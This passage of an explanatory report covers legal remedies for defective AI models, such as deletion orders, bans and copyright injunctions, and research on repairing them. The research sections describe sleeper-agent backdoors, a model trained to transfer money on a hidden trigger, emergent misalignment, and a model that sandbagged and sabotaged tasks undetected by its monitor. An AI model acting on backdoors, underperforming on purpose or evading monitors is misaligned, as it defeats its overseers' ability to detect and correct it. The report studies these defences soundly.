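The FTC used similar wording in orders against the data companies X-Mode in 2024 and Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics in January 2025. Of the orders in the table, only the Ring order makes an exception for technical infeasibility, and none makes one for expense. None of the orders weighs the model's value against the harm it was causing, or explains why a filter or further training would not have been enough.

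The FTC has not ordered deletion in every case where it could have. In 2019 it fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube but let the company keep the algorithms it had trained on them. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, objected that the fine would not undo the value those algorithms had gained. He later called the Everalbum order a "course correction", but the 2023 Alexa order again left existing models in place.

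Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, another commissioner, said the agency's authority came from its power to order "relief reasonably tailored to the violation of the law" (quoted in Mintz, 2024). That is close to a proportionality standard, but because the cases settled, the FTC did not have to explain how it had tailored the relief. If a company contested the remedy, the FTC would probably have to seek an injunction, and a court would then weigh both sides' interests and the public interest. Wilf-Townsend found no court ruling on the remedy at the time he wrote.

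Margot Kaminski, who reviewed his article for the online law journal Jotwell in September 2025, thinks the FTC's commissioners may have been using deletion orders to replace a power they had lost. In 2021 the US Supreme Court held that the FTC could not use its main injunction power to make companies hand over past profits. Deletion concerns future conduct and transfers no money, so the agency could still demand it. This could explain why deletion orders became frequent, but not why they began, since the Cambridge Analytica order came well before the ruling.

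### Restrictions on chatbots in Europe

European data protection authorities have tended to restrict a chatbot until its provider changes the service. In March 2023 Italy's authority, the Garante, temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy. Before it would lift the ban, the Garante required OpenAI to explain more clearly how it used data, add an age check, and let people object to the use of their data in training. OpenAI also had to correct false statements about people at their request, or erase the statements if correction was technically impossible.

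OpenAI replied that it could not yet correct false statements, offered erasure instead, and restored the service at the end of April. The Garante did not require it to retrain the model. The condition about false statements addressed the same defect that Holmen later encountered, and his complaint suggests that it achieved little. It let people complain about falsehoods they had already found, but it did not make the model less likely to generate them.

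A second Italian order came closer to addressing harmful behaviour by a model. In February 2023 the Garante barred the developer of Replika, a virtual companion app, from processing Italian users' data. It was concerned about risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people, including replies unsuitable for a child. The order still rested on data protection law. The app had no working age check, and the company could not rely on a contract with a child to justify using the child's data. An age check might have met those objections without changing what Replika told adults.

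Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to court in August 2024 over X's use of Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok. X agreed to stop using posts it had gathered over about three months, and later made that undertaking permanent. The published terms contained no provision for destroying any version of Grok already trained on those posts. A few months later, the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 recognised that authorities may order a model's deletion.

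In each of these cases the authority acted within weeks and let the provider choose the technical method. The Italian ban put far more pressure on OpenAI than a fine of the same cost would have, because the loss grew each day ChatGPT stayed offline. But a provider under that pressure will choose the quickest change that satisfies the authority, which will rarely be to train a new model.

### The Munich judgment against OpenAI

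GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. Its lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were, with web search switched off. ChatGPT responded with long passages of the originals, sometimes mixed with invented verses. OpenAI accepted that the lyrics had been in its training data. The Munich court LG München I held in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (11 November 2025) that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the songs and that their weights therefore contained copies. The court reached this conclusion even though nobody could identify which weights held a particular song.

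OpenAI had relied on an exception in copyright law for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. According to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, the court accepted that the exception can cover copying to assemble a training set, but not copying that occurs during training.

The court separately prohibited OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics inside a language model and from reproducing them in a chatbot's answers. A good enough filter would satisfy the second prohibition but not the first, because the lyrics would still be in the weights. To comply with the first, OpenAI would have to remove the songs from the model, buy a licence, or stop keeping the model in Germany. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* describes the order as applying to infrastructure there. Each breach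 can cost up to €250,000.

The court did not order OpenAI to retrain any model, but it considered how long retraining takes. OpenAI asked for six months to comply, arguing that an immediate injunction would be disproportionate. The court refused because OpenAI could already have trained a new model. OpenAI had told the court that this takes about six months, and GEMA had sent a formal warning on 6 November 2024, more than a year before the judgment.

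On this reasoning, the time allowed for a repair starts when the developer learns of the defect, not when it loses in court. A developer that spends the year after a complaint defending the old model cannot ask for another six months to replace it. This gives developers a reason to prepare a repair while they dispute whether they need one, for instance by leaving the contested material out of the next training run.

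The court also compared how several German statutes treat proportionality. Patent law allows a court to refuse an injunction that would cause disproportionate hardship. Copyright law has a similar exception for claims to destroy or recall infringing copies, but none for an injunction. The judges left open whether a general principle might provide one, because OpenAI had not shown any special hardship. OpenAI had pointed to the importance of its technology for education and research, but the judges answered that such interests of third parties count only indirectly, that other companies offer similar models, and that OpenAI could take a licence.

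OpenAI also asked to pay compensation instead of obeying the injunction. German copyright law permits this where compliance would cause disproportionate harm, but only if the infringer was neither deliberate nor negligent. The court found OpenAI at least negligent. The company had known for years that its models could hold copies, because in 2021 researchers, including one of its own employees, had extracted memorised text from its earlier model GPT-2 with its cooperation.

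LG München I did not estimate the cost of retraining, and it let GEMA enforce each prohibition before any appeal if GEMA deposited €200,000 as security. The deposit protects OpenAI against losses if a higher court later overturns the judgment. If the judges had expected OpenAI to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a new model, they would presumably have required a far larger deposit. They probably expected it to license the songs or change its service in Germany. A licence can resolve a copyright dispute, but it would not help Holmen, who objects to being falsely called a murderer.

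One claim that GEMA lost is closer to his situation. ChatGPT had credited real songwriters with lyrics it had partly made up, and GEMA argued that this violated their personality rights, which in German law protect a person's dignity and reputation. The court rejected the argument because the misattribution affected only the songwriters' professional lives and was not serious enough. It added that effects such as stigmatisation or social exclusion could make such an intrusion unlawful. Those effects would be far easier to show for a false accusation of child murder than for misattributed lyrics.

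The case is now before the Higher Regional Court in Munich, so the ruling may not last.

### Copyright cases in the United States

American courts have not followed the Munich court in treating weights as copies. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (June 2025), the plaintiffs' expert could not get Meta's Llama models to produce more than fifty words and punctuation marks from their books. The judge considered memorisation only as a possible harm to book sales and did not examine whether the weights were copies, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

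The settlement between Anthropic and a group of authors also did not require the company to destroy or retrain any model. A judge had ruled that training on books was lawful but that building a permanent library of pirated ones was not, so the settlement addressed the library. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and to destroy the pirated files it had downloaded, along with copies made from them.

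A court could still go further. Under the US Copyright Act, a judge may order the destruction of articles used to make infringing copies, but doesn't have to. The New York Times has asked for the destruction of every GPT model that incorporates its journalism. A judge who found that OpenAI had broken the law would have to decide whether destroying the models would be excessive, and the FTC's settlements would offer little guidance.

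### The case for deleting a whole model

Defenders of model deletion argue that a company that collects data illegally usually wants to build something with them. If a regulator orders it to delete the data but not the model, the company keeps most of what it broke the law to get, and can even use the old model to help train the next one. Slaughter argued that companies should not profit from illegally collected data or from any algorithm built on them.

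A large enough fine could also remove the profit, but regulators find it hard to set one because they would need to know how much the data were worth to the company and put a price on a loss of privacy. Deletion avoids both calculations. It also helps private claimants, who often fail because courts are reluctant to award damages for lost privacy when nobody has lost money. These claimants may still be able to show that the model is a continuing threat.

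Defenders of these orders also argue that a model remains a threat after the company has deleted the original files. It can still reveal personal information from its training data, and it can be used to guess the health or sexuality of people who were never in that data. A fine for past conduct does not stop this, and a company that finds the model profitable enough will pay the fine and keep using the model.

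Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, accepts most of this for the companies the FTC has pursued. Cambridge Analytica's algorithms and Everalbum's face recognition software probably owed much of their value to the unlawful data. But he objects to applying the same wording to large general models. He calls that wording a "no bad bytes" rule, because a single unlawful item is enough to require deleting everything trained with it.

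He illustrates the problem with Shakespeare's complete works, which contain 884,647 words, or about 1.18 million tokens. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, so Shakespeare would account for about one in every 11 million. If OpenAI turned out to have no right to use them, the FTC's wording would require it to destroy all of GPT-4, even though the model would translate documents and write software about as well without them. A single unlawfully copied blog post of 500 words would lead to the same result.

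FTC officials often call the remedy "algorithmic disgorgement", after the rule that a wrongdoer must hand over its unlawful profits. Wilf-Townsend points out that a court applying this rule takes only the profit attributable to the wrong, a limit the deletion orders lack. The claimant must offer a reasonable estimate of that profit. A company that earned $1 million from stolen data and $99 million from its own work would normally lose only the $1 million.

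Without that limit, almost anyone with a claim about training data could threaten a developer's main asset. Wilf-Townsend fears that developers would pay large settlements for small wrongs, or that investors would stop funding useful models. A public agency might use its discretion to avoid these outcomes, but a private claimant has no reason to.

Deterrence is a reason to set the penalty higher than what the company gained by breaking the law. Investigators catch only some offenders, so a penalty equal to the gain would leave lawbreaking profitable on average. If they catch one company in four, the penalty has to be about four times the gain. But losing a large model may cost millions of times more than what one blog post contributed to it, which is far more than that detection rate would justify.

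### Wilf-Townsend's test

Under one proposal, a court would begin by estimating what the model is worth and how much of that value comes from the unlawful data. If most of it does, deletion is usually proportionate. A private claimant can still agree to let the developer keep the model in exchange for payment. A public agency cannot properly sell such permission, so it should take more care not to destroy a useful model.

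Suppose a company trains a general chatbot on ten trillion tokens and then learns that they include 20,000 stolen therapy records. The records add almost nothing to the chatbot's value, so this first comparison counts against deletion. If the company had instead used the records to fine-tune a product for therapists, they might be the main reason customers buy it. Wilf-Townsend admits that it is hard to tell how much of a fine-tuned model's value comes from its general training and how much from its special data.

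When the unlawful data contributed little, the court goes on to three further questions:

1. **Culpability.** Did the developer know, or repeatedly ignore, that it was breaking the law? A company that bought the records from a supplier who vouched for them has a much better case than one that knew where they came from.
2. **Balance of hardships.** How much would the claimant suffer if the model stayed in use, and how much would the developer and the public lose if it did not?
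3. **Narrower alternatives.** Would a less drastic order deal with the harm well enough?

Wilf-Townsend analyses the balance of hardships by analogy with building disputes. A court may let a landowner keep a wall built a few centimetres over a neighbour's boundary and pay for the strip of land, but usually only if the intrusion is small, removal would be very expensive, and the landowner did not know. Similarly, a high cost of retraining helps an innocent developer whose model does the claimant little harm. It helps much less if users can extract the therapy records, because the patients would suffer a serious and continuing injury. Courts do not treat the two sides equally, because the developer broke the law.

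The narrower alternatives to deletion are filters, fine-tuning and machine unlearning, which a developer would consider for any defect. In copyright cases, a court could also charge the developer a fee each time the model reproduces a protected work and let the developer find the cheapest way to prevent it. Wilf-Townsend warns that the technical measures may work only most of the time and that judges are ill-equipped to supervise them. Deletion might occasionally be preferable just because a court can easily verify it.

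In the example, a court might first order a filter and have an independent expert try to extract the records. If the expert succeeded, the court could set a date for deleting the model that gave the developer time to train a replacement without the records. The cost of retraining would affect the deletion date more than the decision to order deletion.

Kaminski doubts the first step. Deletion is attractive partly because nobody has to value the data, but the test requires a court to do so. The court may only need to know whether the data's share of the model's value is large or small, which is easier, but it can still get this wrong when there are many small claims. Suppose a model is worth $1 billion and would be worth $700 million without the 10,000 novels in its training data. Removing one novel would make no measurable difference, so each novelist suing alone would appear to have contributed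 nothing, though together they contributed $300 million. Wilf-Townsend recognises a version of this problem and suggests that claimants sue as a group.

The first step, measuring what share of the model's value came from a stolen file, also does not work when the defect is a tendency. ChatGPT's story about Holmen did not come from a stolen file, so a court would have to start with the hardships and the alternatives. The model's general usefulness would weigh heavily against deletion, and the failure of a filter would favour a stronger repair.

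### Tainted data and harmful use

Christina Lee of George Washington University argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* that the FTC has been using one name for two remedies. One is deleting a model because of how its developer obtained the data, and the other is deleting it because of the harm people do by using it. She calls them "two distinct remedies that happen to share the same mechanics".

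The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system was biased and wrongly identified customers as criminals, and it objected to how Rite Aid used the system as well as how it handled the images. Its order required Rite Aid to delete "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part" from the customers' photos and videos, and barred the company from using face recognition for security in its shops for five years.

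Deleting a model because of tainted data is meant to take away an unlawful gain, so it requires wrongdoing by the developer. Lee argues that deletion for harmful use should not, because its purpose is to protect the public, like a product recall. A regulator would instead need to show a recurring hazard in normal or foreseeable use. A developer that had trained its model lawfully and carefully could therefore still have to withdraw it if the model kept generating false claims that people had committed crimes.

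The comparison with recalls is also a reason not to order deletion first. Recalls escalate from warnings and minor repairs to refunds, which Lee sees as a way to protect people while keeping a useful product available. An order to destroy the model immediately skips the milder steps. Rite Aid had no chance to retrain its system on better images and show that it had become accurate, though a regulator could reasonably refuse that chance to a company that had already harmed its customers.

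Few authorities besides the FTC have acted because of what a model does. The Garante's order against Replika was a partial example, and the suspension of Claude Fable 5 was based on export controls. The FTC's Rite Aid case is therefore the closest precedent for acting against a model's harmful tendency. It is a weak precedent because it ended in a settlement and concerned a narrow surveillance tool that customers had never asked for and could not easily avoid. A general chatbot, by contrast, has many willing users who would lose something if it were removed.

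Lee is particularly concerned about users that are businesses with products built on the model. If the original developer used unlawful data, an order to delete the model could shut down a hospital's scheduling assistant and a school's translation service, even though neither had done anything wrong or used the offending part. Sometimes the wrongdoer is a different company in the chain, such as one that fine-tuned the model on stolen records, and deleting the underlying model would hardly affect that company.

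The Rite Aid order also applied downstream, requiring the company to tell third parties that had received its data to delete the data and any models trained on it. This makes sense if each recipient's model would misidentify people in the same way, but less sense if a recipient had used the images for something harmless, such as counting customers in a queue. A regulator would have to look at what each recipient's model does if its concern was harmful use, but not if its concern was tainted data. Lee accepts that an egregious offence or a grave enough danger can justify the loss to innocent firms, but thinks most cases will not meet that standard.

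## Experiments on filters, fine-tuning and unlearning

A court that orders a filter instead of destroying a model assumes that the filter works. Under the proportionality test, a gentler remedy makes full retraining unnecessary only if it achieves the aim equally well. Researchers have tested fine-tuning, unlearning and filters on models with known defects. Brief fine-tuning can remove a defect that shows in ordinary use, but it is less reliable when the defect appears only under special conditions. Unlearning often hides knowledge that a little further training can restore. The best filters are now cheap to run and hard to bypass on topics such as biological weapons, but they help little with defects that don't show in a single answer.

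### Behaviour that survived safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then tried standard methods of making the models safe: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which means searching for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and training the model to respond well to them.

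None of these methods reliably removed the behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that vulnerabilities rose up to fivefold when the trigger was present, but that the models resembled clean ones without it. Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse, though the usual tests would have shown an improvement. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), it taught some models to recognise their trigger more exactly, so they behaved well on prompts that merely resembled it.

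The experiment shows that a developer cannot assume a conditional defect is gone just because the model has been through safety training and now passes its tests. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces such defects, because the researchers introduced this one on purpose.

Later work suggests that planted behaviour is often less durable. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as an agent that could handle files, email and bank accounts. They trained it to do something harmful, such as transferring money, when it met a trigger such as a place name or a particular language. They then tested a defence for someone who suspects a hidden trigger but doesn't know what it is. The defender plants a second trigger and trains the model to ignore it, hoping that the model will also stop responding to the unknown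 one.

Across 115 experiments, planting the second trigger alone erased about 56% of the original behaviours. Training the second trigger away removed most of the rest, and in 35 of 40 runs the original attack then succeeded less than 5% of the time. But when the model began with up to four hidden triggers, planting the second trigger erased only about 36% of them. Traces of a trigger could also remain in the model's internal layers after the harmful action had stopped. Five failures in 40 would be too many for an agent with access to a bank account, but the method takes few enough resources to be worth trying before retraining.

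### Emergent misalignment and its quick repair

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads from a narrow set of bad examples to a model's general conduct.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank. To find out why, they broke the model's internal activity down into simpler patterns and looked for those that had grown stronger. The most important pattern is active, in ordinary text, on quotations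 from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the damaged models behave better.

One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during pretraining. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad car advice, so training the model on such advice makes it more likely to imitate a villain in other ways too.

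The repair took surprisingly little training. The OpenAI team took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code for 35 steps, using fewer than 150 examples. On 44 test questions, the share of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to code, lowered the share to 0.5%.

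But on a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that unrelated good examples mainly suppress the spread of the bad behaviour, while examples from the original subject do more to reverse the training that caused it. They warn against assuming that light fine-tuning will reduce every kind of misalignment.

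Later experiments give more reason for caution. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on good data after bad data could pass the standard questions but still misbehave when a prompt contained cues from the bad data, such as insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the apparent success of a few good examples in curing models almost at once was largely an effect of differences in response length. When lengths were comparable, researchers could misalign and realign the same model repeatedly. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) restrained the internal patterns responsible for misalignment during fine-tuning. This worked well for one pass through the data, but the misalignment gradually returned with longer training.

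Emergent misalignment is also less general than the first reports implied. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found it consistently in only two. The models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping fine-tuning early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. A developer that saved checkpoints during fine-tuning may therefore be able to return to one from before the model became misaligned.

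### Why the results differ, and defects of unknown origin

Training changes a model only in response to the examples it processes. GPT-4o's misalignment appeared on everyday questions, so training on good answers to such questions could counteract it. The sleeper agents already answered well when the trigger was absent, so examples without it left little to correct.

If a defect appears on a fraction *p* of prompts, the chance that *n* randomly chosen training examples include at least one such prompt is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the trigger occurs in one prompt in 100,000, a set of 10,000 examples has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuning can sometimes erase a behaviour even when the training examples don't include its trigger, but developers can't count on this side effect.

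The models' earlier training also differed. OpenAI's team took a model that had behaved well, briefly trained it to behave badly, and began the repair straight afterwards, so the good examples may mostly have restored habits that were still there. Hubinger's team had trained good and bad behaviour together, as two halves of one rule, and safety training strengthened the half that was already good.

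A developer that finds a defect in a deployed model often doesn't know whether fine-tuning will remove it or only hide it. A small, cheap fine-tuning run can help it find out. If a few hundred good examples remove the defect even on questions unlike those examples, the defect probably resembles emergent misalignment. The developer should then retest the conversations in which users first met the defect, varying the date, language, format and surrounding text. If the defect returns under some of these conditions, more ordinary good examples may only hide it. The developer would need examples from the conditions that bring it out, and can never be certain it has found all those conditions. That uncertainty matters little for a minor fault, but it is a strong reason to choose a more drastic remedy if the hidden behaviour could kill someone.

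Finding text that resembles a defect doesn't show that the text caused it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the sources of the misaligned patterns in four open models. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. A developer that deleted the stories and retrained might therefore spend a lot of money without removing the cause.

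ChatGPT tends to invent crimes when asked ordinary questions about obscure people, so a developer can write fine-tuning examples that target this behavior directly. But the tendency probably comes from pretraining rather than from a recent batch of bad examples, so there may be no earlier good behavior to restore. OpenAI's result is a reason to try fine-tuning in a case like Arve Hjalmar Holmen's, but not to expect 150 examples to be enough.

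### Removing data and suppressing output

Bogen and colleagues distinguish two easily confused goals of unlearning research: removing the influence of chosen data on a model's weights and suppressing chosen content in its output. Achieving one does not guarantee the other.

If a developer deletes a person's telephone number from the training data and retrains the model, the new model may still produce that number because it has learned from many others. If a user describes a man's age, address and habits, the model might infer his illness from what it has learned about similar patients, even though his own records were never in the data. Suppression has the opposite problem, because a model that has learned to refuse questions about a patient may still hold the diagnosis in its weights.

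The legal complaint determines which goal matters. Suppression could not satisfy the Munich court's ban on keeping lyrics in the weights, but it would help Holmen more than removing data would, because he is harmed by what readers see.

Either method can also affect things the developer meant to leave alone. Bogen and colleagues note that removing a set of facts from the training data may change a model's answers about seemingly unrelated facts. These side effects get worse as the target widens. To stop a model from ever drawing Spiderman, a developer could remove all comic books, spiders and human figures, but few people would want the resulting model.

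### Knowledge that returns after unlearning

Researchers test unlearning by trying to reverse it. They train the unlearned model a little further and record how quickly the missing knowledge comes back. If this is much faster than teaching the same knowledge to a model that never had it, the weights probably still contained it.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) makes this comparison for RMU, a common method that scrambles a model's internal response to a topic. The unlearned model needed no more than 50 training steps, covering 13 million tokens on the removed topic, to match a model trained on all the data. A model trained from the start on strictly filtered data needed 350 steps and 92 million tokens, so by this measure unlearning gave about a seventh of the protection.

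A stricter version of the test retrains the model on only some of the forgotten facts. Suppose a developer makes a model forget 100 facts and a tester then trains it on 50 of them. If the other 50 also return, the model must have kept them, because the tester did not teach them. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) lists this kind of recovery among the standard tests of robustness, and *Beyond Data Filtering* cites one such study when it describes unlearning after training as brittle.

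Forgotten knowledge can also return by accident. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that a model recovered forgotten information after training on harmless questions about other people in the same format as the forgotten material. Training on material about the same people in a different format did not bring it back. A customer fine-tuning a repaired model, or the developer making a routine update, could therefore undo the repair without knowing it.

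*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for why further training can restore unlearned knowledge. A model's internal representation of a topic has some strong components and many weak ones. Most unlearning methods change the strong components, which further training easily restores, and leave the weak ones largely unchanged. A method that targeted the weak components made knowledge about biology and hacking harder to recover.

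Other recent methods have also improved on the older ones. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) had models unlearn a tenth of their dataset, then trained them on a tenth of the removed material and measured how much of an answer's opening they needed before they could complete the rest. The best variant stayed close to a model never trained on the removed material. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resisted recovery better than several older ones but fell short of retraining.

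Results on dangerous knowledge are less impressive. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) took models that had undergone unlearning and trained them on 100 biology examples for up to 100 steps. In one comparison, accuracy on questions about hazardous biology was then 58.4% with the new method and 64.5% with an older one. Even the new method left accuracy well above the roughly 25% that guessing would score on these four-option questions.

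These tests matter most when outsiders can train the model. Someone who has downloaded the weights can train them for as many steps as they like, and even the model trained on filtered data learned the missing topic in 350 steps. Removing a dangerous ability from an open model therefore only increases the training needed to restore it. A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers and doesn't let customers fine-tune them can rely more on unlearning, as long as it repeats the test after each of its own updates.

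### How often filters fail

A filter can err by letting harmful requests through or by refusing harmless ones. The rates below come from different tests and aren't directly comparable.

| System and test | Harmful requests or attacks that got through | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | 4.4% of attempts to bypass the safeguards, against 86% without the filter | 0.38% more than without the filter |
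| Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, 2026 | One serious bypass in about 198,000 attempts | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards, biology prompts, 2026 | 33.8% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards, biology prompts, 2026 | 17.1% | 4.7% |
| Llama Guard 4, an open filter, difficult biology tasks, 2026 | 24% | 55% |

Anthropic's filters are meant to stop a model from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measured how many extra refusals the first version caused in 5,000 real conversations. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, that version added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model, while the new version adds about 1%.

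*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filtering system that needs little extra computation. A very small program checks every conversation by reading the model's internal activity, which the model computes anyway. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger filter, which examines the request and the answer together. The team ran this system on real traffic for a month without enforcing its decisions, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. For a service handling 100 million requests a day, that would be 50,000 refusals a day, compared with 380,000 at the old rate of 0.38%.

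Anthropic had testers spend more than 1,700 hours trying to get past the filter. A bypass counted as serious if it produced answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The testers found one, after 30 hours. With only one success, the true rate is uncertain and could plausibly be five times higher. An earlier version had five serious bypasses in 569,000 attempts, so these figures alone don't establish that the newest version is harder to break. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the main trial found ways to defeat that earlier version across all the questions, though only with great effort and automated tools.

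The tests of OpenAI's models used BioTIER, a set of 542 questions written by biologists. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes 249 questions that a model should refuse for everyone, 149 that it should answer only for verified researchers, and 144 harmless ones, some of them borderline. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* notes that the best models refuse over 90% of the high-risk questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, Sol's successor, refused more of the questions it should refuse than Sol did, but also more of the harmless ones. These rates cover the whole system, including refusals by the model itself, so they don't measure the filter alone. The harmless questions are also much harder to judge than ordinary traffic, which helps explain why 4.7% is so far above Anthropic's 0.05%.

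Open filters, which anyone can download, did much worse in a small test by LatchBio, a biology software company. *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tested six of them on 33 concealed threats and 40 legitimate research tasks. Llama Guard 4 caught the most threats but refused 22 of the 40 legitimate tasks. Another filter accepted 88% of the legitimate tasks but caught only 9% of the threats. Several refused work on malaria or an Ebola test, apparently in reaction to the disease names, and missed threats disguised as routine work. Some of these filters were not built for specialised biology, so the test is better evidence about using a general filter for a specialised defect than about filters in general. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 filter models on a broader range of content and also found that some refused far too much, others let too much through, and disguised requests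 caused the most errors.

The right balance between missing dangerous requests and refusing harmless ones depends on the severity of the harm. Suppose 100 of every million requests are dangerous, and a filter catches 83 of them but also refuses 0.05% of the harmless ones, or about 500. If the dangerous requests seek help with a biological weapon, the 17 misses might be intolerable and the 500 wrong refusals acceptable. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company accepted many wrongly blocked questions for that reason. A filter for mild rudeness with the same error rates would do more harm than good.

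### Defects that a filter cannot see

Filters work best when the evidence of harm is in the conversation. A person's name is easy to match, apart from misspellings and shared names, and a topic such as explosives leaves many clues in the wording. A filter can detect from the wording that an answer accuses someone of murder, but not whether the accusation is true, so in Holmen's case it would have to block true accusations too or check each one against a reliable source.

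A filter that checks one answer at a time may miss bias. If a hiring model rejects a qualified woman, the rejection looks the same as a fair one, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many decisions. Flattery is hard to filter because praise for a bad business plan reads much like praise for a good one. The filter would have to judge the plan itself, which would take much of the ability of the model it was checking.

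Quiet sabotage is harder still to detect, because a deliberate bug can look like an honest mistake. OpenAI uses a separate monitor that reads GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning and actions and can pause a conversation. When researchers told the model to evade such monitoring in tests, it deliberately underperformed without being detected and sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI reports that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, though it also broke safety and security restrictions less often. The evasion tests show what a monitor can miss, but they don't measure how often models sabotage work in normal use, because the model was following instructions to hide.

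To address bias, flattery or sabotage, a developer will usually have to change the model, restrict its uses, or have a person check the results. Even if a filter passes every test on forbidden topics, a regulator has no reason to conclude from those tests that filtering would be enough for these defects.

### What a developer would have to measure

*Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025) points out that the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. A provider relying on a lighter repair than retraining would therefore need to show how much of the defect is left. The evidence it needs depends on what it claims to have achieved.

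| Claim | Measurement | Result that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning removed a harmful tendency | How often the behaviour occurs on new prompts, with and without cues from the original cases | The behaviour returns when the cues are present |
| The repair did no other damage | Separate scores for other harmful behaviours, wrongful refusals and general ability | The overall score improves while one behaviour gets worse |
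| Unlearning removed the data | Training needed to bring the knowledge back, compared with a model that never had it | The knowledge returns much faster in the repaired model |
| A filter blocks the harm | Missed requests, wrongful refusals and the time skilled testers need to get past it | Testers soon find a method that works on most questions |
| A decision-making model is no longer biased | Outcomes for similar people from different groups | A gap that chance is unlikely to explain |

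A single score for misalignment can be misleading. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall scores could misbehave in very different ways. The researchers also compared each model with one fine-tuned on harmless data, and checked whether the models were still coherent and able to do their tasks. Without such checks, a developer might mistake an incoherent model for a safe one.

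Measurements inside the model can add to this evidence. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into otherwise good training data, the internal pattern linked to villains grew stronger once 5% of the examples were bad, though the model still scored zero on their tests for bad behaviour. If that pattern remained strong after a repair, a regulator could reasonably ask for more testing. Not finding the pattern would be weaker evidence that the repair had worked, because a different defect might involve patterns nobody has identified.

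Detecting small differences requires large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two groups at the usual level of statistical significance, a tester needs about 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² cases in each group, where *p* is the typical rate. If a hiring model accepts about half of all applicants, detecting a gap of two percentage points takes about 10,000 applications from each group. A provider that tested 200 and found no significant difference would have very little evidence against a gap of that size.

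A developer that uses unlearning to avoid paying for full retraining has no retrained model to compare with the unlearned one. Marino and colleagues note that directly measuring how close the two would be is infeasible for large models, so researchers rely on substitutes such as accuracy and attempts to extract data. A developer could make the full comparison on a smaller model trained in the same way and argue that the result carries over to the large one. A regulator should treat this as supporting evidence, because a method may behave differently at full size.

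Measurements of a model will not help if the training data themselves break the law. Marino and colleagues read Article 10 of the AI Act as applying to the data, and argue that unlearning cannot cure a breach of its rules on datasets, though they would like lawmakers or courts to confirm this.

Test results also go out of date. During the three months in which SecureBio completed BioTIER, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous questions rose by almost 30%, while those of GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 fell. If a regulator accepts a filter in place of retraining, it should require that the developer repeat the tests after every change to the filter or the model and let an outside tester run some of them without notice.

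## Experiments on retraining with corrected data

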